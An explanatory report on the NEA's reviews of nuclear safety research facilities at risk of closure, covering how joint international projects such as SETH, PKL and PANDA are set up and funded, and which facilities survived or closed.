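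The group called for the centre to be set up immediately, although it saw no global danger of losing the expertise in the next two years. The urgency makes sense if training a replacement specialist takes much longer than two years, but the group did not estimate how many specialists the field needed.

### Ageing, control rooms and earthquakes

The 2001 group recommended a second centre of excellence to bring together the scattered data on the ageing of plant materials. The centre would combine a data bank with tools for analysis, and the group hoped it would attract both companies and government agencies. Few facilities could test very large specimens, even though engineers could not yet fully predict the failure of a large structure from small samples. The group suggested that several countries could run such a facility together if it became too expensive for one.

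The group wanted to keep the Halden project in Norway as a centre of excellence for human factors research, which studies how operators and organisations perform. Halden was about to open HAMMLAB 2000, a laboratory with a flexible control room and three plant simulators. The NEA's experts estimated the initial investment at close to US$3 million and annual operating costs at about US$2 million, more than half of which would pay the research staff.

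For fuel, the group wanted to maintain the research reactors CABRI in France, NSRR in Japan, Halden, and BR-2 in Belgium, along with the hot cells that served them. Power companies were keeping fuel in their reactors longer and using more fuel containing plutonium, so regulators needed new data on how such fuel behaves in an accident. To overcome commercial secrecy, the group asked for clearly defined common tasks whose results all contributors could see.

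Laboratories around the world had shake tables for earthquake research with capacities below 100 tonnes, and other industries used them too. Only the Tadotsu table in Japan was in the thousand-tonne class, which made it irreplaceable, and researchers used it exclusively for nuclear equipment and structures. The group wanted the CSNI to monitor large tables and look for opportunities to use them jointly.

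The same group found no need for a major new international facility in plant control or risk assessment. In those fields, it asked the CSNI's working groups to share methods and follow developments in other industries, such as aviation. It also wanted a full review of facilities in the former Soviet Union and in Central and Eastern Europe. The group had already included some Russian facilities because they were large, relatively cheap to use, and sometimes unique.

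### Choices among severe-accident facilities in 2007

The NEA's 2007 group limited its urgent recommendations to action that the CSNI could take in 2006 and 2007. In thermal-hydraulics, it asked the CSNI to support a joint programme at PANDA, which it preferred for its scale, replacement cost and versatility. It made no similar request for PUMA.

The group was more worried about severe accidents. In the short term, closure threatened most of the facilities that could help show what happens in a core just before it melts, how to control combustible gas, and whether water can still cool an overheated core. The group wanted to preserve PHEBUS, QUENCH and MISTRA but proposed a different course for each.

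PHEBUS was a French reactor in which researchers could damage real nuclear fuel and follow the fission products that escaped. Because PHEBUS was expensive and its experiments were slow, the 2007 group left it to the French authorities to propose a programme. A separate group of experts was already assessing possible experiments there on loss of coolant and severe accidents, and the 2007 group expected those experts' advice to help justify any new programme.

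Experimenters use QUENCH, in Germany, to study what happens when water returns to a bundle of overheated and partly damaged fuel rods. The facility was unique and its future was under threat, but experimenters had already used it extensively. The group would therefore support its long-term preservation only if someone could define experiments that would add useful new information. The group asked the German authorities to propose such a programme and the relevant CSNI working group to consider what else QUENCH could do.

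The group made a more direct recommendation for MISTRA, asking the CSNI to organise a joint programme there so that MISTRA and the German facility THAI could continue to complement each other. Researchers at MISTRA replace hydrogen with helium, which is also light but does not burn, and measure in detail how it spreads through several compartments. At THAI, they use hydrogen itself and can study how it burns, as well as how aerosols spread.

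Safety analysts need experiments on both mixing and combustion, because they have to predict where hydrogen will collect before they can predict what happens when it ignites. MISTRA's measurements help them check three-dimensional calculations of the mixing, and THAI's tests cover the combustion. THAI was not at immediate risk of closure, but it could not have replaced MISTRA's detailed measurements. PANDA can also be used to study gas mixing in connected compartments, so the case for preserving MISTRA probably depended more on its instruments than on the subject of its experiments.

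The 2007 group recommended no short-term action for fuel or structural materials, even though it warned that many test reactors were old and would reach the end of their lives unless they were substantially refurbished. According to the NEA's 2021 review, the group placed Halden, NSRR, CABRI, Russia's MIR and Canada's National Research Universal reactor on its long-term monitoring list.

The same monitoring list included the thermal-hydraulics facilities PKL, LSTF, RD-14M, ATLAS in Korea, PACTEL in Finland and PSB-VVER in Russia. The 2007 group also urged the CSNI and the NEA's committee of regulators to remind companies that they are responsible for producing enough data to support their own applications.

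The group found no large facility for four issues: clogged strainers, three-dimensional flow through the core, the long-term behaviour of concrete, and vibrations caused by flowing coolant.

### The facilities at short-term risk in 2021

The NEA's 2021 group named eight facilities at short-term risk: PKL, LSTF, PANDA, THAI, VERDON, CHROMIA, QUENCH and GALAXIE. It encouraged the CSNI to support joint projects at the threatened facilities as far as possible. It did not rank the eight by priority.

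The experts listed PKL and LSTF for the same six subjects: boron dilution, passive safety systems, broken steam generator tubes, natural circulation of water and steam, layers of water at different temperatures, and accidents that begin during shutdown. Comparisons between the two were still useful because their designs differed. The 2021 review does not say which one the group would have kept if the CSNI could support only one.

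LSTF's prospects were also uncertain. According to the summary of the 2021 review, Japan was expected to propose a joint project, but the detailed conclusions described the situation as unclear until Japan decided whether to continue supporting the facility. The 2021 review listed PANDA under both thermal-hydraulics and severe accidents, as the 2007 review had.

THAI had become more important since 2007. The group thought that THAI could take over some of the work of closed Canadian facilities, including tests of hydrogen mixing and of passive recombiners, devices that remove hydrogen without burning it in a flame. If member countries wanted to study how a slow-burning flame turns into a detonation, however, they would need other facilities. The group suggested looking at large ones that a European hydrogen-safety network had identified.

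At VERDON in France, researchers study how fission products leave the fuel and travel at high temperature. CHROMIA, also in France, is a set of smaller installations for studying fission products in the cooling circuit and containment. Together they cover much of the route from damaged fuel towards the environment, so losing either would leave a gap in the experimental evidence.

QUENCH was due to operate until 2022. The group expected it to remain at risk unless a new project went ahead on accident-tolerant fuel, which is designed to withstand an accident better than conventional fuel. GALAXIE, the French fire platform, was new to the list.

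Most of the eight facilities already had a joint project running or planned. The label "short-term risk" therefore covers facilities that were open and busy but depended on one limited project after another. It is less useful for telling whether a facility is between projects or its owner has decided to close it.

The table below summarises the recommendations for the main facilities in the three reviews. "Joint project" includes the looser cooperative programmes proposed in 2001.

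| Facility | Purpose | Year listed | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA | Passive cooling and gas mixing in containments | 2001, 2007, 2021 | Joint project each time |
| PKL | Boron dilution and shutdown accidents | 2001, 2007, 2021 | Joint project in 2001 and 2021; monitoring in 2007 |
| SPES | Full-pressure tests of new designs and emergency procedures | 2001 | Joint project |
| LSTF | Full-pressure tests of reactor cooling | 2001, 2007, 2021 | Monitoring in 2001 and 2007; joint project in 2021 |
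| PUMA | Cooling of boiling water reactors | 2001, 2007 | Monitoring in 2001; second choice to PANDA in 2007 |
| RD-14M | Cooling of heavy-water reactors | 2001, 2007 | Monitoring |
| MACE | Cooling of molten core material outside the vessel | 2001 | Joint project if the host country proposed one |
| RASPLAV | Molten core material in the bottom of the vessel | 2001 | Consider proposals to continue |
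| Halden | Fuel, materials and control-room research | 2001, 2007 | Centre of excellence in 2001; monitoring in 2007 |
| PHEBUS | Damage to real fuel and release of fission products | 2007 | French authorities to propose a programme |
| QUENCH | Cooling of overheated fuel rods | 2007, 2021 | German authorities to propose a programme in 2007; joint project in 2021 |
| MISTRA | Detailed measurement of gas mixing | 2007, 2021 | Joint project in 2007; monitoring in 2021 |
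| THAI | Hydrogen combustion and aerosols | 2007, 2021 | Monitoring in 2007; joint project in 2021 |
| VERDON | Release of fission products from very hot fuel | 2007, 2021 | Monitoring in 2007; joint project in 2021 |
| CHROMIA | Fission products in the cooling circuit and containment | 2007, 2021 | Monitoring in 2007; joint project in 2021 |
| GALAXIE | Fires under nuclear plant conditions | 2021 | Joint project |

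### The long-term monitoring list of 2021

The NEA's 2021 group organised its long-term list by reactor type, so that the CSNI could see whether each type still had the facilities it needed. Leaving out those that had already closed, the facilities for thermal-hydraulics, fuel and reactor physics were:

- Boiling water reactors: PANDA for thermal-hydraulics, NSRR for fuel, and VENUS in Belgium for reactor physics.
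- Pressurised water reactors: PKL, LSTF, ATLAS and the American RBHT rig for thermal-hydraulics, NSRR and CABRI for fuel, and VENUS for reactor physics.
- VVERs, the Russian-designed pressurised water reactors: PSB-VVER and PACTEL for thermal-hydraulics, MIR and CABRI for fuel, and LR-0 in the Czech Republic for reactor physics.
- Heavy-water reactors: Korea's Moderator Cooling Test facility for thermal-hydraulics, and VENUS, ZED-2 in Canada and KUCA in Japan for reactor physics.
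- Advanced light water reactors, which use ordinary water: PKL, LSTF, PANDA and ATLAS for thermal-hydraulics, NSRR and CABRI for fuel, and VENUS for reactor physics.

The group listed two test reactors, BR-2 and the American TREAT, under fuel for all five types. For research on structural materials, it listed LVR-15 in the Czech Republic and the Advanced Test Reactor in the United States.

Severe-accident facilities also tend to serve several reactor types, because molten fuel and hydrogen cause similar problems in each. The group listed VERDON, THAI, PANDA and MISTRA for all five types, and also four facilities for experiments on molten core material: KROTOS and VULCANO in France, TROI in Korea and the MCCI facility in the United States. It listed QUENCH for every type except heavy-water reactors, for which it named two Canadian facilities.

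The group gave specific reasons for three of the entries. RBHT is a bundle of full-length heated rods in which researchers can track how returning water cools the hot surface, and the group considered it unique and expensive to replace. The group added the Moderator Cooling Test facility because heavy-water research in Korea was declining. TROI was one of the few facilities where experimenters could bring a large amount of real core material, about 20 kilograms, into contact with water. It was not close to closure, but NEA projects had not used it for several years.

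Some fields had little spare capacity. PANDA was the only thermal-hydraulic facility on the list for boiling water reactors, and the Korean rig was the only one for heavy-water reactors. Other rigs existed, but the experts did not class them as critical. Without planning to, countries had come close to having one major facility for each reactor type, an arrangement the 2001 group had wanted to study. The experts also assumed that PANDA, THAI and QUENCH would survive their short-term difficulties, so the list partly reflects what they hoped to keep.

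### Spent fuel, cyberattacks and new reactor types

The 2021 group reviewed the storage of spent fuel, which the 2007 group had excluded, because the Fukushima accident had shown that the pools where plants keep this fuel could be vulnerable. If a pool loses its cooling, the water may boil and uncover the fuel. Researchers needed to know how air, steam and sprayed water would then move through the hot fuel, and the group identified three French facilities that could help: MEDEA, ASPIC and MIDITH.

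The group also added a section on cybersecurity and extended the one on earthquakes to include tsunamis and other floods, objects carried by strong winds, and aircraft crashes. It listed facilities for these subjects but did not ask the CSNI to preserve them, because other industries also support this research. This kept the recommendations focused, but it assumes that other industries will maintain facilities suited to nuclear plants. The group rejected that assumption for fire research when it listed GALAXIE.

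The 2021 review describes new designs, including molten salt reactors, which use a hot liquid salt as coolant and sometimes dissolve the fuel in it. They operate near atmospheric pressure, so they avoid some accidents that threaten water-cooled reactors. But the salt can corrode metal, and nickel alloys that resist corrosion become brittle under radiation. Small modular reactors mostly share the safety issues of larger ones, but in remote places it may be hard for operators to respond to an emergency and for inspectors to check that nobody has diverted the fuel. The group did not match these issues to a list of facilities as it had for water-cooled reactors.

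### What TAREF added

For gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors, the 2021 group drew on the NEA's Task Group on Advanced Reactor Experimental Facilities (TAREF), which reported on the two types in 2009 and 2011. Like the SESAR groups, TAREF matched safety issues to facilities.

High-temperature gas-cooled reactors use fuel particles with a ceramic coating that is meant to hold in fission products even during an accident. Designers still have to prove that the coating works. They also need to know how gas flows around the core and how heat leaves the reactor vessel if the coolant stops circulating or loses pressure. Gas-cooled fast reactors heat up more quickly and depend more on active cooling systems. According to the NEA's 2021 review, TAREF found that existing and planned facilities covered all the technical areas of concern and most of the individual issues, and saw no apparent need for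 another facility. Japan's HTTR and the Czech facility HTHL were each among the highest-rated in three of five areas.

TAREF found more gaps in knowledge about sodium-cooled fast reactors. Sodium can burn in air and reacts with water, and in most designs the nuclear reaction speeds up if the sodium boils away. TAREF nevertheless gave first priority to fuel safety and severe accidents, because researchers knew too little about new fuel designs and materials. Thermal-hydraulics and reactor physics came second, because designers could cover the uncertainties with extra safety margins. Sodium fires and structural integrity came third because they depend more on the particular design.

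The most important need was for reactors that could expose new fuel to fast neutrons. India's FBTR was available, and Japan's JOYO was suitable but had to pass a safety review after Fukushima. Researchers had done much of the earlier work between 1970 and 1995, and many of the sodium facilities they used no longer existed. TAREF found no adequate short-term facilities for studying severe accidents with used fuel, and looked to reactors such as TREAT for the medium term.

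Parts of this advice went out of date within a decade. TAREF considered CABRI the most suitable reactor for testing how used fuel from sodium-cooled reactors behaves in an accident, but by 2021 its operator had dismantled the sodium loop that such tests required. France had also decided to shut the MASURCA reactor, which TAREF had recommended for reactor physics. CABRI was still available for research on water-cooled reactors. An inventory therefore has to record what a facility can currently do as well as whether it is open.

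### The 2025 roadmap

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Strategic Roadmap for Nuclear Reactor Safety Research*, published on 23 October 2025, also addresses the shortage of facilities. The 2001 group had expected very few new plants, but the roadmap starts from projections of substantial growth in nuclear capacity and from plans to introduce small modular reactors and other new designs. It warns of a growing gap between what researchers need to test and what they can test in the facilities that remain after important ones closed.

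The Nuclear Energy Agency's urgent priorities are fuels and their cladding, advanced materials, thermal-hydraulics, severe accidents, the long-term operation of existing plants, and new technologies such as advanced manufacturing and artificial intelligence. It recommends coordinated research and funding, and wants governments, regulators, companies and research organisations to work together more closely. Several of these subjects were already on the 2001 group's agenda, but a shortage of test facilities could now delay new reactors as well as weaken oversight of old ones.

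## How does a joint project keep a facility running?

The expert groups can recommend a facility, but they don't fund it. Its owner and the partners in a joint project usually pay to run it. Each project has an end date, so a facility that relies on the partners' money needs a new project every few years.

The arrangement dates to 1958, when the Halden project began in Norway. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Main Benefits from 30 Years of Joint Projects in Nuclear Safety* (2012), governments first used such projects for large undertakings like Dragon, an experimental gas-cooled reactor in the United Kingdom. By the early 1980s, governments were struggling to continue their own safety research without outside support. In 1983, ten countries joined the first NEA project devoted entirely to safety, which used LOFT, a test reactor in Idaho. More than 30 others had followed by 2011.

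### From proposal to agreement

In 2002 the NEA issued guidelines for starting, paying for and managing a project. They leave room for variation, but the usual sequence is:

1. The organisation that runs a facility draws up a programme of experiments, and its country puts a first proposal to the CSNI.
2. If the CSNI endorses the proposal, experts from member countries meet to comment on it. The meeting also gives a first impression of who might join.
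3. The CSNI working group responsible for the subject reviews the proposal. The CSNI can also ask for a second opinion from its Programme Review Group.
4. NEA staff draft an agreement, and the organisation behind the proposal supplies a detailed technical annex.
5. The NEA formally asks member countries whether they want to take part.

If enough of them do, the organisation becomes the project's operating agent and carries out the experiments for all the participants.

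Recruiting partners is the critical step. Each potential partner has to convince its own budget holders that countries share the safety issue, that they would do better to study it together, and that this facility is the right place to do so. Participants in a week of online meetings in January 2023 advised involving regulators, companies and laboratories while a project is still taking shape, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Summary and Main Outcomes of the NEA Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects* (2024). Export controls can prevent some countries from joining.

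A proposal can fail even earlier. SPES dropped out of the common programme proposed in 2001 because its host country did not support it.

Preparing a joint project, agreeing on the contract, running the tests and reporting the results typically takes several years. Joint projects are therefore best suited to questions that don't need a quick answer, and are a poor way to save a facility whose owner plans to close it within months.

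### Who pays

The host country typically pays 50 per cent of the programme's cost, and the other participants share the rest. Their commitment is limited in time and money, which makes it easier for a ministry to approve.

Over the three decades to 2011, most projects lasted three to six years and cost between €1 million and €9 million. The average project lasted four years and cost about €4 million. These Nuclear Energy Agency figures leave out the three largest projects, at Halden, LOFT and the French reactor CABRI. An average project had 15 participating organisations, of which seven were safety organisations, six did research and two came from industry.

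PKL-2, one of a series of projects at the PKL rig, shows what this means for a single partner. NEA News' *NEA joint projects* (2011) gives its budget as €3.9 million from April 2008 to December 2011, and German organisations paid half. The average cost to each of the other countries was:

**partner's share = (total cost − host's share) ÷ number of other countries**

Split equally among the thirteen other countries, this comes to €150,000 each, or about €40,000 a year. The actual contributions may not have been equal, but a country could get the results of eight large experiments for roughly 4% of their cost.

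The projects under way in 2011 varied widely in size:

| Project | Subject | Period | Countries | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIP-2 | Iodine inside the containment | 2011–2014 | 10 | €0.9 million |
| ROSA-2 | Reactor cooling, at LSTF in Japan | 2009–2012 | 14 | €2.7 million |
| PKL-2 | Reactor cooling, at PKL in Germany | 2008–2011 | 14 | €3.9 million |
| PRISME-2 | Fire and smoke spreading between rooms | 2011–2016 | 8 | €7 million |
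| Halden | Fuel, materials and control rooms | 2009–2011 | 18 | About €43 million |
| CABRI | Fuel exposed to sudden bursts of power | 2000–2015 | 12 | About €74 million |

Halden cost about €14 million a year, roughly fourteen times as much as PKL-2. If a partner leaves a small project, the others pay a few thousand euros more a year, but if a partner leaves a test reactor's programme, the budget could fall seriously short.

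Companies as well as governments can pay for tests. From 2001 to 2002, Czech, Hungarian and Slovak electricity companies financed tests in Russia on the bubbler condenser, a structure that limits pressure in the containment of some Russian-designed reactors. The companies had reactors of this type and needed to know whether the structure would withstand an accident.

### Who chooses the tests

Once a project is running, the participants take over responsibility for it from the NEA, though NEA staff still provide administrative and technical help. A management board can change the research programme and decide how to spend the money. A separate group of specialists gives the board technical advice and tells the operating agent what form of data would be most useful.

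The partners can therefore add to the host's programme before it starts and change it as results come in. Some agreements deliberately leave one or two tests open. In the first ROSA project, which ran twelve tests at LSTF from 2006 to 2009, the participants used the open tests to study breaks at the top and bottom of the reactor vessel. The PKL-2 partners also chose their last two tests after seeing earlier results. One was a counterpart to a small-leak test in ROSA-2.

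This flexibility helps attract partners, but they also share the risk that an experiment fails. In 2003 seven countries began a $1.25 million project at PSB-VVER in Russia. They planned five experiments, ending with a large pipe break at full power. The operator ran a preliminary version at 10 per cent power, but several attempts at full power failed. The participants closed the project at the end of 2008 and agreed that they would receive the data if the operator ever completed the test.

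### Who sees the results

Participants have full access to the results from the start and can use them as they wish. The results belong to the participating countries at first, but under a general OECD rule the reports become available to all member countries within three years of the project's end. Most projects also deliver their data, after a period of confidentiality, to the NEA Data Bank, which distributes it to NEA members on request.

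A country that declines to pay for a four-year project may thus have to wait up to seven years from its start for the results. The delay gives countries a reason to join, although some may still prefer to wait and get them free. Partners also get a say in the tests and regular contact with the people who run them, which a country cannot get later from a report.

The NEA wants its members to reach a common view of safety issues, which is difficult if the evidence is kept secret from some of them. Several projects have therefore released selected data early for comparative exercises. In the strictest of these exercises, analysts predict the outcome of an experiment before they see the measurements, so they cannot adjust their codes to fit the results.

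The operating agent is not formally obliged to interpret its data, although the NEA says it should offer a first interpretation. The partners often meet to compare their calculations with the measurements. A small country may gain as much from these meetings as from the data, because its analysts can find out why their code's results differed from everyone else's.

### SETH: two rigs and fifteen countries

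SETH (SESAR Thermal-Hydraulics) was the first new thermal-hydraulic project after the 2001 review. Facility owners usually make the request for a project, but this time the CSNI asked the operators of PKL and PANDA for proposals that matched the expert group's priorities. Specialists from member countries then discussed the proposals. The project began in April 2001 with fifteen countries and a budget of $4.7 million.

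At PKL, the team studied boron dilution. Four tests simulated what happens after a small leak while operators cool the plant by 100 degrees an hour. The rig contained real boric acid, and instruments measured its concentration around the circuit.

The team found that the boron-free water collecting in one place could fill no more than the loop seal, a U-shaped pipe below the steam generator, and part of the pipe leading into it. When circulation restarted, large slugs of this water reached the reactor vessel only from loops that were receiving no emergency coolant. The emergency coolant, which contains boron, had presumably mixed with the water in the other loops. The NEA concluded that dilution can occur in specific circumstances but does not impair safety.

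Another PKL test simulated the loss of normal cooling during shutdown, when the pipes were three-quarters full. It showed how a steam generator on standby could take over removing heat.

PANDA's part of the project concerned hydrogen in the containment. Researchers injected steam, or steam mixed with helium as a substitute for hydrogen, into the facility's connected vessels. They ran one series of tests with plumes rising along a wall, another with plumes rising freely, and a third with horizontal jets. Another test combined steam, air and helium. The researchers measured how fast the gas moved with particle image velocimetry, which uses photographs of tiny particles carried by the flow. They also took samples from 40 points and analysed them with a mass spectrometer.

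The PANDA tests mainly produced measurements detailed enough to check three-dimensional calculations of how gases mix and form layers. They did not settle a safety question as directly as the PKL tests did. Preparation was slow, and the experiments did not begin until 2004. PKL's part of the project ended in June 2005, but after further delays the project board extended the PANDA work to December 2006.

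SETH supported PKL for just over four years and PANDA for almost six. Its budget averaged about $470,000 per rig per year. If the hosts paid the usual half and the total included their share, foreign partners contributed about $235,000 of that. Replacing PANDA would have cost more than $10 million. The foreign money could help persuade a willing owner to keep a rig running, but it was probably too little to change the mind of an owner who wanted to close it.

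### How PANDA moved from project to project

SETH-2 ran from 2007 to 2010 with a budget of $3.2 million. It used both PANDA and MISTRA, which differed in instruments and vessel size and so gave analysts a second check on their codes. It also went beyond simple jets and plumes to study how sprays, coolers and heat sources disturb gas layers.

A project with a smaller budget can be harder to finance if fewer countries join. SETH-2 had a smaller total budget than SETH, but nine participating countries instead of fifteen. If the hosts again paid half and the other countries split the rest equally, each of the others would have paid about $57,000 a year, up from about $31,000. This comparison is rough, because some countries may have joined SETH only for the PKL tests.

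The next project was HYMERES (Hydrogen Mitigation Experiments for Reactor Safety), whose participants also worked with a Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) education programme to train younger specialists. The project after that was named after PANDA. It was one of seven projects due to end in 2024 and 2025. The NEA planned a workshop for September 2024 where operators could present ideas for future research, partly to help maintain facilities at risk once the seven projects had finished.

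A facility whose project is about to expire needs a question that partners still want answered. At PKL, the project that followed SETH cost $1.2 million a year and continued the research on boron dilution. The team found that the boron concentration entering the reactor vessel would not fall below 700 parts per million even in adverse conditions, and that circulation would not restart in several loops at once. The Nuclear Energy Agency then considered the issue closed as far as experiments were concerned. PKL-2 covered other subjects, including how nitrogen affects the steam generators and whether boron could crystallise in the core after a large leak.

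A joint project that answers its questions can leave the facility without its best argument for more money. The owner therefore has an incentive to keep finding new questions, and partners who already know the rig may be inclined to agree that these are worth testing. The main safeguard against unnecessary tests is that the partners have to pay for them.

The timing of contracts also matters because, during a long gap between projects, the owner has to find other work for the crew or pay them to wait. PANDA went from SETH to SETH-2 with little or no interruption, but almost a year passed between the end of the PKL project in May 2007 and the start of PKL-2 in April 2008.

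### How far the centres of excellence got

The centres of excellence that the CSNI endorsed in 2001 were meant to provide more continuity than a single project could. Each would remain a source of expertise after its team had answered a particular question.

Most of what followed was more limited. The proposed centre on iodine and other fission products became BIP, a joint project led by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited that started only in 2007. Researchers measured how iodine sticks to surfaces in the containment and how it escapes again as a gas. The company also gave the partners results from three earlier experiments at its Radioiodine Test Facility. BIP preserved some Canadian expertise and data, but its programme was fixed and covered one part of the subject.

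Work on the contact between molten fuel and water followed a similar course, beginning with SERENA, a programme that compared the computer codes different countries used to predict steam explosions. Specialists concluded that an explosion inside the reactor vessel would not threaten the containment, but they could not rule out damage from one outside the vessel. A joint project with the same name then ran experiments at KROTOS in France and TROI in Korea. The project involved more than one laboratory, as the CSNI had wanted, but again only for a limited time.

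For the ageing of materials, the NEA did create something close to the shared data bank the 2001 group had wanted. Eleven countries pooled records of more than 3,700 pipe failures and defects, and a separate project collected data on cracking and the ageing of cables. In 2011 the NEA combined the work on pipes and cracking into a project called CODAP, which cost only about €120,000 a year.

Halden came closest to the kind of centre the CSNI proposed. It had a permanent team and a broad programme, which the partners renewed every three years. Countries could send staff to work there, and some of these visitors later became recognised experts in fuel safety. But Halden had already been operating this way for more than forty years when the CSNI made its proposal. The proposal led to useful collaborations, but apparently not to a new institution like Halden.

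### What the CSNI decided in 2008

In January 2008 the CSNI responded to the 2007 review by adopting a policy on joint projects. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Collective Statement on Support Facilities for Existing and Advanced Reactors* (2008) summarises the policy as "needs come first". A facility at risk of closure can expect international support only if it can help resolve an issue that needs the nuclear community's attention. Its operator must also be able to adapt to what users want, combine their requests into a workable programme, and produce data they can use.

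The committee agreed with the 2007 group that joint projects were effective at preserving expertise and infrastructure. It said the projects had produced useful safety data, kept unique facilities open, and let experienced specialists pass on their knowledge to younger engineers. The committee and its own experts were judging projects that the committee had promoted. The group could cite specific facilities, but neither it nor the committee compared joint projects with another way of spending the money.

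The CSNI considered the procedure for setting up projects, together with the participants' continuous scrutiny, an appropriate test of which facilities were worth supporting. In effect, it treated countries' willingness to pay for a project as evidence that they needed it.

This sensibly guards against keeping a rig open out of habit, but it works less well for a facility that is valuable mainly as a reserve. Few countries would have paid PKL to prepare for small leaks before Three Mile Island. The CSNI partly allowed for such cases by saying that a facility might also matter because it was unique and important for maintaining competence, but it did not say how much partners should pay for that.

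The CSNI thought that relatively few safety questions remained for existing reactors and wanted any additional projects to pass a careful check of their priority, costs and benefits. But it expected new reactor designs to need research that might require facilities that did not yet exist. It therefore recommended a task group to identify the safety issues, decide which data industry should provide, and suggest efficient ways of obtaining the rest. TAREF's two reports later addressed much of this.

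### Do projects pay for upkeep?

One objection to this system is that partners pay for experiments, but the owner still needs a building, a permanent crew and money for the next refurbishment. The Nuclear Energy Agency partly concedes this in its 2024 summary, which says that helping to develop and maintain core research capabilities is "not the primary mission" of its safety projects, although experts said the projects had contributed to it effectively.

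While a project is running, its tests also keep the equipment in order and the staff in practice, because a rig with faulty valves or an inexperienced crew cannot produce reliable data. Some partners have even paid for new capability. The first phase of RASPLAV, a project in Russia on molten reactor cores, was mainly for building up the equipment and the methods of analysis. SETH-2 was more typical, as its organisers designed it to need as little investment in the facilities as possible.

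The objection is stronger once a project ends. The LOFT project cost about $100 million, more than twenty times as much as SETH, and its eight experiments produced data that analysts used for years afterwards. The facility was generally considered irreplaceable, but the project made no provision for keeping it. The budget was for tests, and nobody had taken on the costs that would follow.

The partners' exact contribution to upkeep is hard to determine because the NEA publishes total budgets, which do not separate the cost of an experiment from the wages and repairs that a facility would need anyway. Under the agreements, the owner bears the risk of gaps between projects and decides whether to continue.

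The NEA's 2024 summary identifies the cost of building, operating, maintaining and adapting facilities as the main threat to research capabilities. It calls for long-term international commitments to most nuclear safety research infrastructure. That would be a considerable change, because partners can currently leave a project after a few years, which is partly why they find it easy to join.

The existing partners may have little more money to offer. A few government organisations fund most of the projects, and some have warned that they cannot join more if that increases their total spending. A new project for one threatened rig could therefore leave less money for another.

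Participants in the 2023 meetings suggested recruiting more companies, which could pay part of a country's contribution, and more countries that have recently turned to nuclear power. They also wanted to group complementary facilities under a common agreement, as the NEA had already done for fuel tests in its FIDES framework. Each option has difficulties. For instance, companies may be reluctant to share data on products they are about to sell, and regulators have to avoid conflicts of interest.

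### Paying for access: the OFFERR scheme

The European Union has tried a different approach with OFFERR, a project that supports researchers who want to use other organisations' nuclear facilities. Euratom, the EU's nuclear research programme, funds it with a grant running from September 2022 to August 2026. The French electricity company EDF coordinates the project, and SNETP, a European association for nuclear research, publishes the catalogue of facilities.

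SNETP's *European User Facility Network Catalogue of Facilities* (2025) lists more than 230 facilities in eight fields, including research reactors, microscopes and computer simulation centres. Several also appear in the NEA's reviews, including QUENCH, MISTRA, KROTOS, CHROMIA and GALAXIE.

In an NEA project, a group of countries usually commits to a programme at one or two facilities for several years. OFFERR instead lets individual users search the catalogue for a suitable facility. This is probably more useful to a small research team that needs a particular measurement and could not organise an international project. Visiting users can fill spare time on the equipment and bring the owner new contacts, but the owner can be less sure of next year's income than with an NEA project.

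OFFERR does not solve the problem of upkeep either. In the catalogue's preface, SNETP's president lists better access to facilities and a sound financial basis for operating and maintaining them as separate needs. He also calls for new facilities, noting that Europe built some of its main ones 60 years ago.

The catalogue depends on owners to submit their facilities, and its preface encourages more of them to do so. PANDA is missing from the index, although several other Swiss facilities are listed. Some entries are older than the September 2025 edition in which they appear, such as the March 2023 entry for BR1, a Belgian research reactor. It describes the equipment, gives a contact and confirms that the reactor is available for "fast track" work, but readers would have to ask the owner how long its funding will last.

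## Did the reviews keep facilities open?

Most of the medium-sized rigs for which the CSNI arranged joint projects stayed open years longer than the experts had expected, but several large test reactors closed even though the reviews had listed them as important. It is harder to tell how much the reviews helped the surviving rigs stay open, because the CSNI helps only facilities that their host countries are willing to pay for, and most of the evidence comes from the NEA's own groups.

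### What happened to the facilities at risk

The table below covers facilities that the experts considered in short-term danger in at least one review. The results up to 2021 come from the NEA's 2007 and 2021 reviews. A dash means the 2021 status is the latest given here.

| Facility | At short-term risk in | Action | Status in 2021 | Status since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA | 2001, 2007, 2021 | SETH, SETH-2 and HYMERES projects | Open | Latest project due to end by 2025 |
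| PKL | 2001, 2007, 2021 | SETH, then a series of PKL projects | Open | Closed after final tests in 2024 |
| SPES | 2001 | No project, for want of host support | Not on the list of critical facilities | – |
| RASPLAV | 2001 | MASCA project | Not on the list of critical facilities | – |
| MACE | 2001 | MCCI project | New rig planned for the ROSAU project | ROSAU has ended |
| FARO | 2001 | Proposal for a specialists' meeting | Closed | – |
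| KROTOS | 2001 | SERENA programme and project | Open | In the 2025 European catalogue |
| PHEBUS | 2007 | French authorities to propose a programme | Closed | In final shutdown |
| QUENCH | 2007, 2021 | German authorities to propose a programme; later the QUENCH-ATF project | Open | In the 2025 European catalogue |
| MISTRA | 2007 | SETH-2 project | Open | In a project that began in October 2025 |
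| APEX, PUMA, VULCANO | 2007 | No CSNI action recommended | Open | – |
| CTF, LSVCTF, ARTIST, COMET | 2007 | No CSNI action recommended | Closed | – |
| LSTF | 2021 | ROSA and ROSA-2 projects | Open, but Japan's support uncertain | – |
| THAI | 2021 | THEMIS project | Open | – |
| VERDON, CHROMIA | 2021 | ESTER project | Open | ESTER has ended; successor planned for 2026–2029 |
| GALAXIE | 2021 | PRISME projects | Open | In the 2025 European catalogue |

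SNETP publishes the European catalogue for the OFFERR scheme. Some of its entries are several years old, so a listing is only weak evidence that a facility is still busy.

The 2007 group wrote in one table that PKL was no longer in near-term danger, but in another it listed PKL among the facilities that might close in 2006 or 2007. It recommended no action because LSTF, which could do similar work, seemed safe from closure.

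In 1999 the experts expected PKL to close within two years, but it ran until 2024. Its last joint project, ETHARINUS, began in October 2020 and had 24 partners from 13 countries, according to the NEA. A lack of international interest is therefore unlikely to explain the closure.

The NEA (2026) says that losing PKL meant losing expertise as well as experimental capacity. It warns that the gap will widen without coordinated action, and it has drawn up a plan for a thermal-hydraulics framework called ATHENA. The NEA's *Strengthening thermal-hydraulics research in nuclear safety* lists PKL, MISTRA and the Finnish rig PWR PACTEL among the facilities in SYSTHER, a joint project whose partners first met in October 2025. Since Framatome has dismantled PKL, the partners will presumably use the fifteen completed tests that the company offered.

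The other facilities listed in 2021 still depend on short projects. The SEAKNOT survey listed no programme at PANDA for 2025–2030. The ESTER project at CHROMIA and VERDON has ended, and the NEA plans to continue the research in a project called FORESEEN. That project will add AMIX, a facility at Idaho National Laboratory where researchers will measure how fission products escape from irradiated fuel containing a little chromium.

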